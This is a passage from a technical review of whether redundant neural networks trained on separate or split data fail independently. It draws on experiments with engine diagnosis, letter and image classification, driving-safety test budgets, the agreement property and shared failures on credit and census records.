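Here E is the added error, meaning error beyond the unavoidable minimum, and δ is the correlation between the networks' errors in estimating the probabilities. With three networks, lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the system's added error from 93% of a single network's to 67%. This gain disappears if the smaller training sets raise each network's added error by 40%. The formula can't use the engine correlations directly, because they describe right and wrong answers instead of estimated probabilities.

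The engine study does not show how much splitting the data hurts each network's performance. Every network was trained on 150 examples, whether or not it shared them with another network, so the comparison of correlations is fair. But Sharkey and Sharkey report no network trained on all 1,350 examples, which a builder could train instead of splitting the data nine ways.

The researchers preferred methods that change the kind of information each network receives. One method was to use different sensors. Among networks trained on pressure, temperature or both, three-quarters of the correlations between networks trained on different data types were within 0.05 of zero. The other method was to distort the inputs, for example by passing the pressure readings through an untrained network with random weights and training a new network on the result. Every network can then learn from the same engine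 cycles, so none has to be trained on fewer examples.

### Choosing the networks after training

Sharkey and Sharkey also advised builders to train more networks than they need and keep a combination that works well together. To compare combinations, they defined four levels of diversity based on how a set of networks fails on a given test set.

| Level | Failures on the test set | Result of a majority vote |
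|---|---|---|
| 1 | No input defeats more than one network | Always right |
| 2 | Some coincident failures, but never in a majority of the networks | Always right |
| 3 | Some inputs defeat half or more of the networks, but none defeats all | Sometimes not right |
| 4 | At least one input defeats every network | Wrong or undecided on at least that input |

Level 1 needs at least three networks and Level 2 at least five. Removing networks from a set at Level 2 or 3 can move it to a better level. Nagao and Machida's five object detectors would be at Level 4, since all five failed on some of the same objects.

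Brown and colleagues object that one bad case can demote an otherwise good set of networks to Level 4. They compare two imaginary sets on 100 test cases. In one, every network fails on 15 of the cases, and in the other on five, yet both are at Level 4. They suggest reporting the share of cases at each level instead. The number of test cases also matters, because adding cases can worsen the networks' level but never improve it. Level 1 on 314 cases is therefore a much weaker result than Level 1 on a million.

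Sharkey and Sharkey used the correlations to look for engine-monitoring networks that seldom failed together. They found three, trained on different types of data, with no coincident failures on the 314 test cases. A majority vote among the three was right on all 314 cases and on all 100 in the second test set. Sharkey, Sharkey and Chandroth (1996) had already reported the system's perfect score in *Diverse neural net solutions to a fault diagnosis problem* and attributed it to diversity.

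The perfect score on the 314 cases is weak evidence, because Sharkey and Sharkey used those same cases to choose the networks in the system. Taking one network of each data type gives 81 × 81 × 81, or 531,441, possible combinations. They did not try them all, but with so many available, some were likely to avoid coincident failures on a small test set by luck. They also measured the improvement against the average network, whereas choosing a single pressure network with the same 314 cases would have produced one with only two errors.

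Only the 100 fresh cases test the chosen system fairly, and 100 is too few. A system that fails on 3% of inputs, a worse rate than the average pressure network's 1.7%, has about a 5% chance of passing all 100. The average pressure network would have about a one in five chance of doing so, and the best pressure network about an even chance.

A second trio combined a network trained on the original pressure data with two trained on distorted versions. These networks made two, six and about fourteen errors on the 314 cases, and no two failed on the same case. Networks that failed independently at those rates would share no errors about two times in three, so this result does not show that the trio did better than independent networks would. As before, the distortions had been selected using the same 314 cases. The vote again got all 100 fresh cases right.

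Neither trio was made simply by splitting the training data. Both trios show that three networks with different inputs can form a good system, but they provide no evidence that three pressure networks trained on separate parts of the data would do as well. Sharkey, Chandroth and Sharkey's *A Multi-Net System for the Fault Diagnosis of a Diesel Engine* describes a later system that outperformed its component networks, a decision-tree program and a human expert. Some networks in that system were also given only part of the task, so its success does not show how much separate data helped either.

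### Overproduce and choose

Partridge and Yates developed selection more systematically in *Engineering Multiversion Neural-Net Systems* (1996). They made it a general principle to produce more networks than the system needs and then choose the best subset, and they tested three ways of choosing. Their 1997 experiment applied the principle on a much larger scale, with 20,000 distorted images of capital letters in 20 fonts. The networks had to identify each letter from 16 numbers describing its image.

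They trained about 130 networks of two types and chose nine using the first 16,000 images, from which they had also drawn the training data. They favoured networks that seldom failed together and that succeeded on difficult images. They measured an image's difficulty by counting how many of the trained networks got it wrong. This count gives a direct estimate of the difficulty function, for which Eckhardt and Lee had used invented figures.

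Partridge and Yates then tested the chosen networks on the other 4,000 images. Their measure of diversity runs from 0, when every failure is common to all nine networks, to 1, when no two fail together. For the set chosen to maximise it, diversity fell only from 0.836 on the selection images to 0.814 on the new ones. This test had thousands of images and many errors, while the engine study had far fewer cases for checking whether the selected diversity would hold on new data.

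The nine networks were highly diverse, but their combined vote was less accurate than the best single network. Requiring at least five of the nine to be right gave 85.9%, compared with 88.6% for the best network. The networks averaged 79.8%, and the worst recognised only about a third of the letters. The selection procedure had kept poor networks because they failed differently from the others. Brown and colleagues report that the researcher Ludmila Kuncheva reached a similar conclusion after extensive experiments, finding that diversity alone was a poor predictor of a combined system's accuracy.

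Other ways of combining the same nine networks worked better. Taking the most popular letter raised accuracy to 91.1%, because wrong votes are often spread over several letters and the right one can win with fewer than five. Averaging the networks' numerical outputs gave 93.0%, and giving more weight to the better networks gave 94.6%. Taking the most popular answer would not help a pedestrian detector that only outputs yes or no, since all wrong votes go to the same answer. Averaging could still help if the channels output confidence scores.

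Selection can also mean leaving out networks that make the combination worse. *Ensembling Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wu and Tang, 2002) showed that combining many of the available networks may be better than combining all of them. But selection requires running every candidate on the same labelled cases, and the chosen networks are then known to complement each other only on inputs like those. A selection set without night scenes, for example, cannot reveal which pedestrian detectors fail together at night.

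The fresh test set must also be large enough to support the reliability the builder wants to claim. To show with 95% confidence that two channels fail together on fewer than one input in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 new, representative cases with no coincident failures, far more than the 100 cases in the Sharkeys' second test set.

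## Splitting an image training set between two networks

The Sharkeys' engine networks made about five errors each, too few to measure a correlation precisely. Gottschalk and colleagues ran a similar comparison on image collections where every network failed thousands of times. They also varied the networks' architecture and initialisation separately from the data, so the three effects can be told apart.

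One collection, EMNIST, contains small grey images of handwritten characters. Gottschalk and colleagues used only the letters, 60,000 of them for training, 20,000 for validation (checking progress during training) and the remaining 65,600 for testing. The other, CIFAR-10, contains small colour photographs of animals and machines in ten classes. The team trained on 37,500 of these, validated on 12,500 and tested on 10,000.

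Each run produced two networks, which differed in up to three ways:

- **Training data.** Both networks learned from the same images, or the training and validation images were divided into two parts with no image in common.
- **Architecture.** Both had two convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters, or one of them had a third.
- **Initialisation.** Both drew their random starting weights from the same type of distribution, or one used a uniform distribution and the other a normal one.

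This gives eight combinations. The researchers ran each ten times and averaged the results.

| Training data | Architecture | Initialisation | EMNIST correlation | EMNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 correlation | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | same | 0.71 | 91.17% | 0.73 | 72.27% |
| same | same | different | 0.71 | 91.17% | 0.74 | 72.19% |
| same | different | same | 0.71 | 91.13% | 0.74 | 72.08% |
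| same | different | different | 0.71 | 91.13% | 0.74 | 72.14% |
| separate | same | same | 0.58 | 89.65% | 0.66 | 66.10% |
| separate | same | different | 0.58 | 89.76% | 0.65 | 66.08% |
| separate | different | same | 0.57 | 89.74% | 0.66 | 66.29% |
| separate | different | different | 0.58 | 89.62% | 0.65 | 66.30% |

Separate data reduced the failure correlation from about 0.71 to 0.58 on EMNIST and from about 0.73 to 0.65 on CIFAR-10. The other two changes moved it by 0.01 at most. A statistical test rejected independence for every combination on both datasets.

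The result for architecture is weak evidence about architecture in general, because one extra layer is a small change. Nagao and Machida compared object detectors of quite different designs and found that changing which detector another was paired with could halve the errors the two shared. YOLOv8n and its close relative YOLOv5n were both wrong on 15.6% of objects, while YOLOv8n and FCOS, which has a different design, were both wrong on 7.8%.

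### Lower correlation, weaker networks

The networks trained on separate data were also less accurate, so the fall in correlation does not show that the pair became safer. Gottschalk and colleagues do not list joint failure rates for the eight combinations. The table below gives approximate rates for the pairs with the same architecture and initialisation, calculated from the correlation formula by assuming that both networks in a pair fail equally often.

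| Collection and training data | One network fails | Both fail (calculated) | Both would fail if independent | Shared-failure fraction (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, same | 8.8% | 6.5% | 0.8% | 74% |
| EMNIST, separate | 10.4% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, same | 27.7% | 22.3% | 7.7% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, separate | 33.9% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 78% |

On EMNIST, the effects of lower correlation and weaker networks cancel out almost exactly. On CIFAR-10, two networks trained on separate data fail together nearly a fifth more often than two trained on shared data. Rounding in the published correlations could change the CIFAR-10 figures by about 0.1 percentage points and the EMNIST figures by less.

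How to interpret this depends on how many images each network learned from, and the paper's account of that is hard to reconcile with its own table. Gottschalk and colleagues state that they trained every network on only half of the training data, so that the pairs sharing data would not benefit from twice as many images. If so, all the networks for one collection should be about equally accurate, but those with separate data are 1.5 percentage points less accurate on EMNIST and 6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, far more than the variation between runs.

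A difference in quality between the halves is unlikely to explain the published averages, even if the shared-data pairs always used the better half. The worse half would have to yield networks about 3 points less accurate than the better half on EMNIST and 12 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, and random halves of one collection would hardly differ that much. The gap looks more like the result of training the shared-data networks on the whole training set.

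If the paper's statement is right, the amount of data was the same throughout and separation alone lowered the correlation. The loss of accuracy would then be unexplained. The calculation would also overstate the benefit of splitting, because a builder who did not split the data could train both networks on all of it and would probably get better networks than those in the table.

If the shared-data networks did use the whole set, the table compares the options open to a builder with a fixed collection of images. Splitting the collection doesn't help on EMNIST and does harm on CIFAR-10. But in that case the correlations reflect two changes, because the networks with separate data also had half as many examples. A network trained on fewer images makes more mistakes that depend on which images it saw, and another network is less likely to share those mistakes.

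Under this second reading, separate data could still help when the training sets are the same size. Suppose two networks trained on the same half had the accuracy of the separate-data networks but kept the shared-data correlation. By the same formula, they would fail together on 7.7% of EMNIST letters, compared with 6.5% for networks trained on different halves. On CIFAR-10 the figures would be 27.9% and 26.3%. The same-half figures are only a guess, since the experiment may not have included such networks. Under either reading, dividing a fixed collection between two networks does not make them fail together less often than training both on all of it.

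Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two sets of 30,000. They trained one network on each set and added the two networks' scores to get a combined answer. They did this for three versions of a compact network that stores each weight in one or two bits.

On 10,000 test digits, networks trained on half the images made 44 to 70 errors each. Combined pairs of them made 43 to 50, about the same as the 39 to 49 errors of single networks trained on all 60,000 images. Doran and Reif considered this a promising direction. However, when they combined networks that had all been trained on the full set and differed only in how many bits they used, the pairs made 34 to 37 errors. The differences are only a handful of digits, so this is weak evidence in favour of training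 both networks on the full set.

Doran and Reif do not report how often the networks trained on half the data failed on the same digit. For the networks trained on the full set, the published rates imply failure correlations between 0.53 and 0.67, so their errors were largely shared even on a task with over 99% accuracy.

### Reducing correlation without splitting the data

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to make the networks differ through training. Both networks learned from the same EMNIST images, but whenever one gave a wrong answer, the training procedure penalised the other for assigning probability to that answer. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and slightly reduced average accuracy. The pair's joint accuracy rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5%.

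The paper first defines joint accuracy as the share of images that at least one network gets right, and later as the accuracy of the pair's combined answer. The starting value of 93.5% fits the first definition, since the calculated joint failure rate is 6.5%. By that definition, the penalty removed about one in seven of the joint failures, while separate data removed almost none at a similar correlation. The penalty did better because its networks stayed more accurate.

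A much heavier penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to roughly 72%. Selecting the pair with the lowest correlation would therefore have meant selecting one of the worst pairs. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) reports a related problem in groups of language models, where common measures of diversity largely reflect the members' accuracy. It recommends comparing a group with its strongest member and adjusting for accuracy before attributing any improvement to diversity.

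### Confident mistakes are shared mistakes

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, separately built networks are correlated because inputs differ in difficulty. If this is right, the correlation should be weaker among images of similar difficulty. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this prediction, using the networks' uncertainty to measure difficulty.

A classifier gives every class a probability. The entropy of these probabilities is near zero when one class gets almost all of the probability and highest when it is spread evenly. The researchers added the two networks' entropies for each image, sorted the images by the total, divided them into eight equal groups and calculated the failure correlation within each group. The table shows five of the groups, for pairs with the same architecture and initialisation.

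| Group, by uncertainty | EMNIST, same data | EMNIST, separate data | CIFAR-10, same data | CIFAR-10, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 8 (least confident) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

When the networks are confident, they almost never disagree, so they fail on nearly the same images and the correlation between their failures is close to 1. Some of these shared failures may come from wrong labels or from letters that look like other letters, which no division of the training data would correct. The paper does not report how many failures each confidence group contains, and the most confident groups probably contain few.

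The correlation falls to about 0.25 where the networks' uncertainty is highest, but statistical tests still reject independence. This is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee, because uncertainty is only a rough substitute for the difficulty function, and images within one group can still differ in difficulty.

On EMNIST, separate data made the most difference in groups 6 and 7, where the networks were fairly unsure and their answers probably depended on which examples each was trained on. It made almost no difference in the most confident groups. This is a poor result for a safety system, because a car can slow down when its pedestrian detectors are unsure, but it has no warning when both are confidently wrong.

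### How many frames a safety test needs

In their most favourable scenario, Gottschalk and colleagues set a limit of one fatal perception failure per five billion kilometres. They start from German traffic in 2019, which had about one death per 250 million kilometres. They then require automated driving to be ten times safer and allow perception failures to cause half of the remaining fatal accidents.

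To support such a limit with 95% confidence, a failure-free test has to cover about three times that distance. If the failure rate per kilometre is p, the chance of driving N kilometres without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ, or approximately e^(−pN), which drops below 5% once N exceeds 3/p. The test therefore has to cover 15 billion kilometres. If one labelled frame every ten metres is enough, it needs 1.5 trillion frames. If each frame takes five minutes to label at the German minimum wage, the labels would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's annual economic output.

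With two independent channels, each channel's failure rate only has to be below one in about 70,000 kilometres. Gottschalk and colleagues test each channel separately and require 97.5% confidence for each, which raises the factor from three to 3.7. Each channel then needs about 260,000 kilometres of testing, and the two together need 52 million frames.

With a failure correlation ρ of 0.01, the joint failure rate is about ρ times the failure rate of one channel. Each channel may therefore fail at most 100 times as often as the whole system, or once in 50 million kilometres. The last row of the table uses the same method with the correlation measured on EMNIST with separate data.

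| System | Permitted failures of each channel | Labelled test frames |
|---|---|---|
| One system, tested directly | 1 in 5 billion km | 1.5 trillion |
| Two channels, independent | 1 in 70,000 km | 52 million |
| Two channels, ρ = 0.01 | 1 in 50 million km | 37 billion |
| Two channels, ρ = 0.58 (calculated) | 1 in 2.9 billion km | 2.1 trillion |

At a correlation of 0.58, testing the channels separately takes more data than testing the whole system, because each channel must be nearly as reliable as the system and both must be tested. Separate testing saves data only when the correlation is below about 0.4. Using the same frames for both channels would halve the total, but this would still be about 70% of the data needed to test the whole system directly.

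The figure for independent channels also depends on the unit used to count failures. Gottschalk and colleagues count failures per kilometre and convert to frames at the end, so they treat two channels as failing together if both fail anywhere in the same kilometre. Counting per frame throughout would reduce the figure from 52 million frames to about 5 million but would not change the figure for direct testing.

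### Why low correlation is as hard to prove as safety

A builder could try to measure the correlation and, if it is low enough, use the result to justify the smaller test. The correlation must be no larger than the failure rate of one channel, about 1 in 70,000, to give roughly the benefit of independence. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data a builder would need to show this even if the true correlation were zero.

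A correlation measured on N inputs has a random error of about 1/√N. If p is the limit for the whole system, the limit for each channel is √p, and the error has to be smaller than that:

z/√N ≤ √p, so N ≥ z²/p

Here z depends on the confidence required, and z² is about 2.7 in the best case. Testing the whole system directly takes 3/p frames. Proving low correlation therefore takes about 1.35 trillion frames, compared with 1.5 trillion for direct testing.

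The formula is an approximation and may be unreliable for such rare failures, but there is a simpler reason to expect the same answer. The correlation depends on how often both channels fail together, which is when the system fails. In a system that meets the limit, this happens less than once in five billion kilometres. A shorter test would probably include no joint failures, even if the system missed the limit by a small factor.

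Independence would therefore have to be justified by something other than counting failures. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that a direct test would take more than a billion hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. It instead assumes a limited form of independence between sensing systems, on the grounds that some pairs of sensors make completely uncorrelated errors. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), using sensors that work on different principles can often minimise the common causes of poor performance but cannot entirely eliminate them. Neither argument supports assuming independence between two networks that use the same camera and differ only in their training images.

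As a simple way to imitate different sensors, Gottschalk and colleagues trained five networks on three-dimensional models of handwritten digits, using a different viewing angle for each network. The average failure correlation was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks trained separately on the same EMNIST letters. But the individual networks misclassified 18% to 30% of the digits, and all five failed together on about 3%. Even with the lowest correlation from any of their experiments, they expected to reduce the test data needed by at most a factor of ten.

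### From letters to roads and runways

The networks were small and the images simple, yet even the better CIFAR-10 networks failed on more than a quarter of the test photographs. A correlation measured at that failure rate may not apply to channels that fail once in 70,000 kilometres. The correlation could well be higher in a better system, since more training may remove the mistakes that depend on which images a network saw, much as Knight and Leveson suspected that testing removes individual slips. Both halves also came from the same collection, so the experiment did not test the effect of splitting data by source.

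No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment on driving or aviation images. Nagao and Machida varied the detector and the camera position, but not the training data. To test camera position, they ran YOLOv8n on images from simulated cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart on the same car. The detector got 15.5% of objects wrong in both views with two cameras, and 9.7% wrong in all five views with five cameras. Both figures were well above those for the same number of differently designed detectors sharing one camera. However, Nagao and Machida scored every camera on the objects visible from the central one, which puts the other cameras at a disadvantage.

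Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, studied redundant networks for reading traffic signs and for driving in the same simulator. They consider independent errors unlikely and include the overlap in errors between channels in their reliability model. They focus mainly on hardware faults and cyberattacks, and on restoring damaged networks by reloading them. A data-splitting experiment on road images would supply the overlap figures such a model needs.

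In aviation, *LARD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for detecting runways during landing, comes closer. Its images come from several generators, and its experiments train detectors on one image source, on all but one, or on all of them to measure how well they generalise. The detectors trained on one source are the channels that splitting the training set by source would produce. Running them on the same landing images and counting the runways that both detectors in a pair miss would show whether separate sources reduce coincident failures by more than they weaken each detector.

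## Same data or separate data: controlled comparisons at equal size

An experiment can isolate the effect of separate data only if every network gets the same number of training examples, and it is unclear whether Gottschalk and colleagues ensured this. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, randomly drew two non-overlapping training sets of equal size from one collection and trained the same kind of classifier on each. On new inputs, the two classifiers disagreed about as often as either one was wrong.

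Nakkiran and Bansal call this the agreement property. It held approximately for ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. It also held for decision trees and kernel methods, which are not neural networks, and for weak classifiers as well as strong ones. In all these tests, training continued until the classifier made no errors on its own training examples.

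### At least half of the failures are shared

Suppose both classifiers fail at rate p, and both fail together at rate J. Exactly one of them is then wrong on a share 2(p − J) of inputs, and they disagree on all of these. They also disagree on some of their joint failures, because two wrong answers can differ. If d is the share of joint failures on which the wrong answers differ, then

disagreement = 2(p − J) + dJ.

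The agreement property makes the left side equal to p, which gives

J = p / (2 − d).

The shared-failure fraction is therefore 1/(2 − d). It is one half if the classifiers always make the same mistake when both are wrong, and higher if their mistakes sometimes differ. A pedestrian detector that outputs only yes or no has one possible wrong output for each input, so d is zero and half of each channel's failures are shared.

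Classifiers with the agreement property are far from independent. If two classifiers failed independently, each on 10% of inputs, they would disagree on at least 18% of inputs and share a tenth of their failures. Under the agreement property, they disagree on 10% and share at least half. When failures are rare, sharing half of them means a failure correlation of almost 0.5. The pedestrian example illustrating Eckhardt and Lee's model used invented difficulties, but its shared-failure fraction of 42% was not far below half.

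Nakkiran and Bansal tested and rejected one possible explanation of the property, that every input is either so easy that all classifiers get it right or so hard that they all guess at random. If this were true, a second classifier's guess on a hard input would match the first one's exactly as often as the correct answer does, and the property would follow. But many inputs fall between these extremes. Some produce more errors than disagreements and others more disagreements than errors, and the two kinds roughly cancel out over the whole test set.

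### What a new random seed does on its own

The agreement property alone does not show that separate data helps, because networks trained on the same data might also have it. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) compared the two cases in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*. Some pairs of networks learned from disjoint halves of the training data. Other pairs learned from the same images and differed only in their random seed, which set either the initial weights or the order of the images.

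Networks trained on the same data disagreed almost as much as those trained on separate data. Across many training settings, the error rate was typically 0.9 to 1.0 times the disagreement rate for pairs with separate data, and 1.0 to 1.3 times for pairs with the same data. If the disagreement rate is c times the error rate, the fraction of failures that a pair shares is (2 − c)/(2 − d), where d is the fraction of shared failures on which the two networks give different wrong answers. This is at least 1 − c/2, so pairs with separate data typically shared at least 44% to 50% of their failures, and pairs with the same data at least 50% to 62%.

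Jiang and colleagues also published averages for networks trained on 10,000 images each, which allow a comparison with training sets of equal size. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Collection | What differs between the networks | Error | Disagreement | Minimum shared-failure fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | initial weights | 33.7% | 30.7% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 | initial weights and training images | 33.6% | 34.8% | 48% |
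| CIFAR-100 | initial weights | 68.1% | 59.5% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | initial weights and training images | 67.9% | 69.5% | 49% |

The error rates are nearly the same with and without separate data, so differences in accuracy do not confound this comparison as they did in Gottschalk and colleagues' table. If d is also the same, separate data reduced joint failures by about 12% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. The true reduction is probably smaller, because networks that share data are likely to make the same mistake more often, which would give them a lower d and fewer joint failures than this calculation assumes. The estimated reductions for Gottschalk and colleagues' networks, which relied on a guess about same-half training, were 6% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on EMNIST.

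On the other hand, the table slightly understates the effect of separate data if some of the compared pairs had training images in common. This is possible because the averages cover 100 networks, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, enough for at most five completely separate training sets of 10,000.

On these figures, most of the difference between two networks comes from the random seed. In the ship's engine monitor, by contrast, small networks that differed only in their starting weights made nearly identical errors. A larger network can fit the same examples in many different ways, and the seed affects which one it finds.

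### Why disagreement matches error, and when it stops

Jiang and colleagues explain the agreement property through calibration. They consider a very large number of networks trained by the same process, all voting on each image. The votes are calibrated if, among the images that 80% of the networks label "pedestrian", 80% contain a pedestrian, and likewise for every other percentage.

In that group of images, two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. The error rate is also 32%. Of the images, 80% contain a pedestrian, and a network misses it with probability 0.2, which contributes 16%. The other 20% are empty, and a network reports a pedestrian with probability 0.8, which contributes another 16%. The two rates match at every level of agreement, so they are equal overall.

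Both networks are wrong on 16% of the group (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²), which is half the error rate. Four-fifths of these joint failures occur on the empty images, where most networks falsely detect a pedestrian.

The theorem extends to tasks with many classes, where a weaker form of calibration, averaged over the classes, is enough. If calibration is imperfect, disagreement and error differ by at most the calibration error. The proof does not depend on where the randomness comes from, so it covers both new seeds and new training sets. It does not explain why trained networks should be calibrated. Jiang and colleagues state that checking calibration in a new setting requires labelled test data. According to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), the earlier studies of agreement do not provide conditions under which independently trained models will agree.

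Nakkiran and Bansal warn that the property weakens on inputs unlike the training data. Jiang and colleagues measured this on PACS, a collection of images of the same seven classes in four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches). They trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on all four. Both networks in a pair started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and learned from the same PACS images. The last column is again calculated.

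| Trained on | Tested on | Error | Disagreement | Minimum shared-failure fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| photographs | photographs | 2.5% | 3.2% | 34% |
| cartoons | art | 25.6% | 25.3% | 50% |
| sketches | photographs | 52.0% | 29.1% | 72% |
| photographs | sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% | 83% |
| photographs | cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% | 84% |

The property held for most changes of style but failed in the three cases at the bottom. Networks trained on photographs got two-thirds of the cartoons wrong and usually gave the same answers as each other.

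A car with two channels can count disagreements on the road without knowing the correct answers. If its builder relied on the agreement property, a disagreement rate of 21% would suggest that both channels fail on 10% to 21% of inputs, but both networks failed on at least 57% of the cartoons.

Training the second network on different photographs would probably not have helped much, since neither network would have seen a cartoon. Splitting the data by source, with one network trained on photographs and the other on art, could have helped. The networks trained on art were wrong on only 32% of cartoons, so such a pair could not have failed together on more than 32%. The benefit would come partly from art being better preparation for cartoons, which a builder may not know in advance.

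In the first row of the table, where error rates were 2% to 5%, networks tested on their own style disagreed up to a third more often than they erred, so the guaranteed share of common failures fell to about 34%. Jiang and colleagues also saw a larger departure from the property in networks trained on all of MNIST, an easy task. The figure of one half is therefore less certain for accurate networks, and none of these experiments came near the error rates a safety-critical channel needs.

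### The gain from separate data

By Popov and Littlewood's reasoning, separate data removes the extra joint failures that come from chance gaps in a shared training set. Let θ_S(x) be the probability, over random seeds, that a network trained on the set S fails on input x. The extra joint failures on x equal the variance of θ_S(x) across training sets, and averaging over inputs gives the total reduction:

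gain = E_x[ Var_S[θ_S(x)] ].

A variance cannot be negative, so at equal size separate data never raises the average rate of joint failure. The gain matters most for methods whose result hardly depends on the seed. Some simple methods, such as logistic regression, produce practically the same classifier every time they run on the same data. Two channels trained with such a method on one training set would share all their failures, and only separate data would make them differ.

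The formula also divides a network's failures according to what would prevent a second network from repeating them. If d is zero, a second network in the CIFAR-10 experiment would avoid about 46% of the first network's failures with a new seed alone, and another 6% with separate training images. The remaining 48% or so are the effect of difficulty, which no random partition can reduce.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, came close to measuring θ_S(x) directly by training 60,000 networks on the same CIFAR-10 images with different seeds. The networks averaged 94.4% accuracy, but their chances of failure on particular images varied widely. On one test image 36.2% of the networks were right, so θ_S was 0.64, and on another 60.7% were right, so θ_S was 0.39. Jordan used only one training set, but the gain from separate data depends on how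 θ_S changes between training sets. Repeating the measurement on a few dozen separate training sets, with far fewer seeds for each, would give a direct estimate.

The guarantee holds only on average over all possible training sets, so a particular pair of shards can still do worse than a pair trained on the same data. It also assumes that both channels use the same training process. If their designs differ, the variance becomes a covariance between the two designs' values of θ_S(x). This covariance is usually positive, since a gap in the data tends to harm both designs, but it could be negative if the examples that help one design harm the other.

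### Why the gain shrinks as datasets grow

Small samples from the same source can differ a great deal, but very large ones contain much the same information. As training sets grow, θ_S(x) therefore usually depends less on which examples were drawn, and its variance falls.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) analyse a case in which a rare group is missing from the training data by chance, and every network trained on that data fails on the group's members. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a wheelchair user, and a network recognises wheelchair users if it has seen one in training and fails on them otherwise. The chance that n training images include no wheelchair users is 0.999ⁿ.

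| Images for each network | Both fail on wheelchair users, same data | Both fail, separate data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 14% | 23 points |
| 3,000 | 5.0% | 0.2% | 4.7 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.7 points |

The gain from separate data shrinks quickly as the datasets grow, but the ratio between the two columns increases. Separate data reduces joint failure by a factor of less than three with 1,000 images and about 150 with 5,000. Large datasets also have gaps, because some situations occur only once in a million images. The gain from separating large datasets may be too small to notice when averaged over all inputs but still matter in very rare situations. None of the experiments described here is large enough to test this.

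If the two sets of 1,000 images were pooled, there would be a 14% chance that the pooled set contained no wheelchair user. This is the same as the joint failure rate with separate sets, and each network would fail less often. A comparison at equal size leaves out this option, which is available to anyone who already has both sets.

Cohen and colleagues prove that overcoming chance gaps of this kind may take more data, even if a single dataset is already large enough for good overall accuracy. To bring the joint failure rate on the worst-case input below γ, the total amount of data may have to grow in proportion to log(1/γ). In the wheelchair example, training more networks on the original 1,000 images would not lower the joint failure rate. Reaching a rate of 0.1% would take about seven times as much data, and reaching one in a million would take about fourteen times as much.

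In the opposite case, the seed causes the failures on an input. Cohen and colleagues consider training methods for which two independent training sets, used with the same seed, lead to the same answer on any given input with probability at least 1 − r. If a single network fails on an input with probability q, where q is less than one half, then for at least a share 1 − √r of training sets, k networks trained on the same data with new seeds all fail on that input with probability at most (2q + √r)ᵏ. With q = 0.05, r = 0.01 and three networks, the probability that all three fail is at most 0.8% for at least 90% of training sets.

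A method designed to give consistent results across datasets can also produce diverse networks, because the seed remains as the main source of variation. But such methods need a great deal of data, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that giving each network its own training set is usually more efficient unless a builder needs the stability for some other reason.

### Credit, census and law-school records

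Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, used records about people to test the effect of sharing training data. They were concerned that organisations using similar algorithms might all fail the same individuals. In the "fixed" condition, they trained every model on the same n records. In the "disjoint" condition, they trained each model on a different set of n records, so the amount of data per model was the same in both conditions.

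The records came from 1,000 German credit contracts, a US census survey of 3.6 million people, and 21,790 law students. Bommasani and colleagues trained logistic regression, support vector machines, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, and averaged the results over 25 trials. They divided the share of people whom every model failed by the share expected if failures were independent. For example, if two models each fail 20% of people and their failures are independent, both should fail the same person 4% of the time. If this happens 6% of the time, the ratio is 1.5.

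The error rates in the two conditions were nearly identical, but the ratio was usually higher when the models shared data. Exceptions included logistic regression on the census records, where the disjoint condition was sometimes no better and sometimes worse.

Noise probably explains part of this. Few people are failed by every model, so the ratio is unstable, and the credit experiment had only about 200 people in its test set. The experiment's design also allows real exceptions, because one credit model predicted whether a loan was good or bad, while the other predicted whether it exceeded a certain amount. The gain from separate data was therefore a covariance, which can be negative, and the guarantee for identical channels did not apply.

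The different tasks also make this weaker evidence about redundant channels. Two models that predict different things from the same records are less likely to fail on the same people than two pedestrian detectors are to fail on the same image. The effect probably has the same direction for channels that do the same task, but its size may differ.

As the training sets grew, the fixed and disjoint conditions generally converged, as expected from the variance formula. However, Bommasani and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the amount of data and the ratio. On the credit and law-school records, models trained on shared data still failed more of the same people after the two conditions reached equal error rates, so equal accuracy does not show that the effect has disappeared.

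### Sharing a pretrained base

Two channels with separate training sets may still share a large dataset if both start from the same pretrained network. Developers train this network on a broad collection, then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the task. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists a shared pretrained network as one of three ways errors can become correlated, even when the fine-tuning data differ.

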